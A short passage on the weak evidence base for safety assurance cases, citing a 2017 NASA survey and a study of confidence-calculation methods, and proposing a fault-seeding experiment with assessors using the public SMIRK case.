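Little research addresses this question. For a NASA report published in 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners to collect evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. Such a survey can show what experienced people believe, but not whether a regulator with a safety case makes better decisions than one without.

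In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined methods for calculating numerical confidence in an assurance argument. They found that the methods' supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or historical study, and that the methods could give implausible answers in other cases. A reviewer should therefore be wary of a single confidence figure for a whole case.

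SMIRK would suit the missing experiment because everything in it is public. Researchers could plant known faults in copies of the case, such as a limit that changes between the requirement and the test report. One group of assessors would receive the full argument, another only the test results and requirements, and a third the full argument with instructions to look for defeaters. Comparing the share of faults each group found and how many assessors still approved the system would show whether the argument helps people notice problems or reassures them too early.
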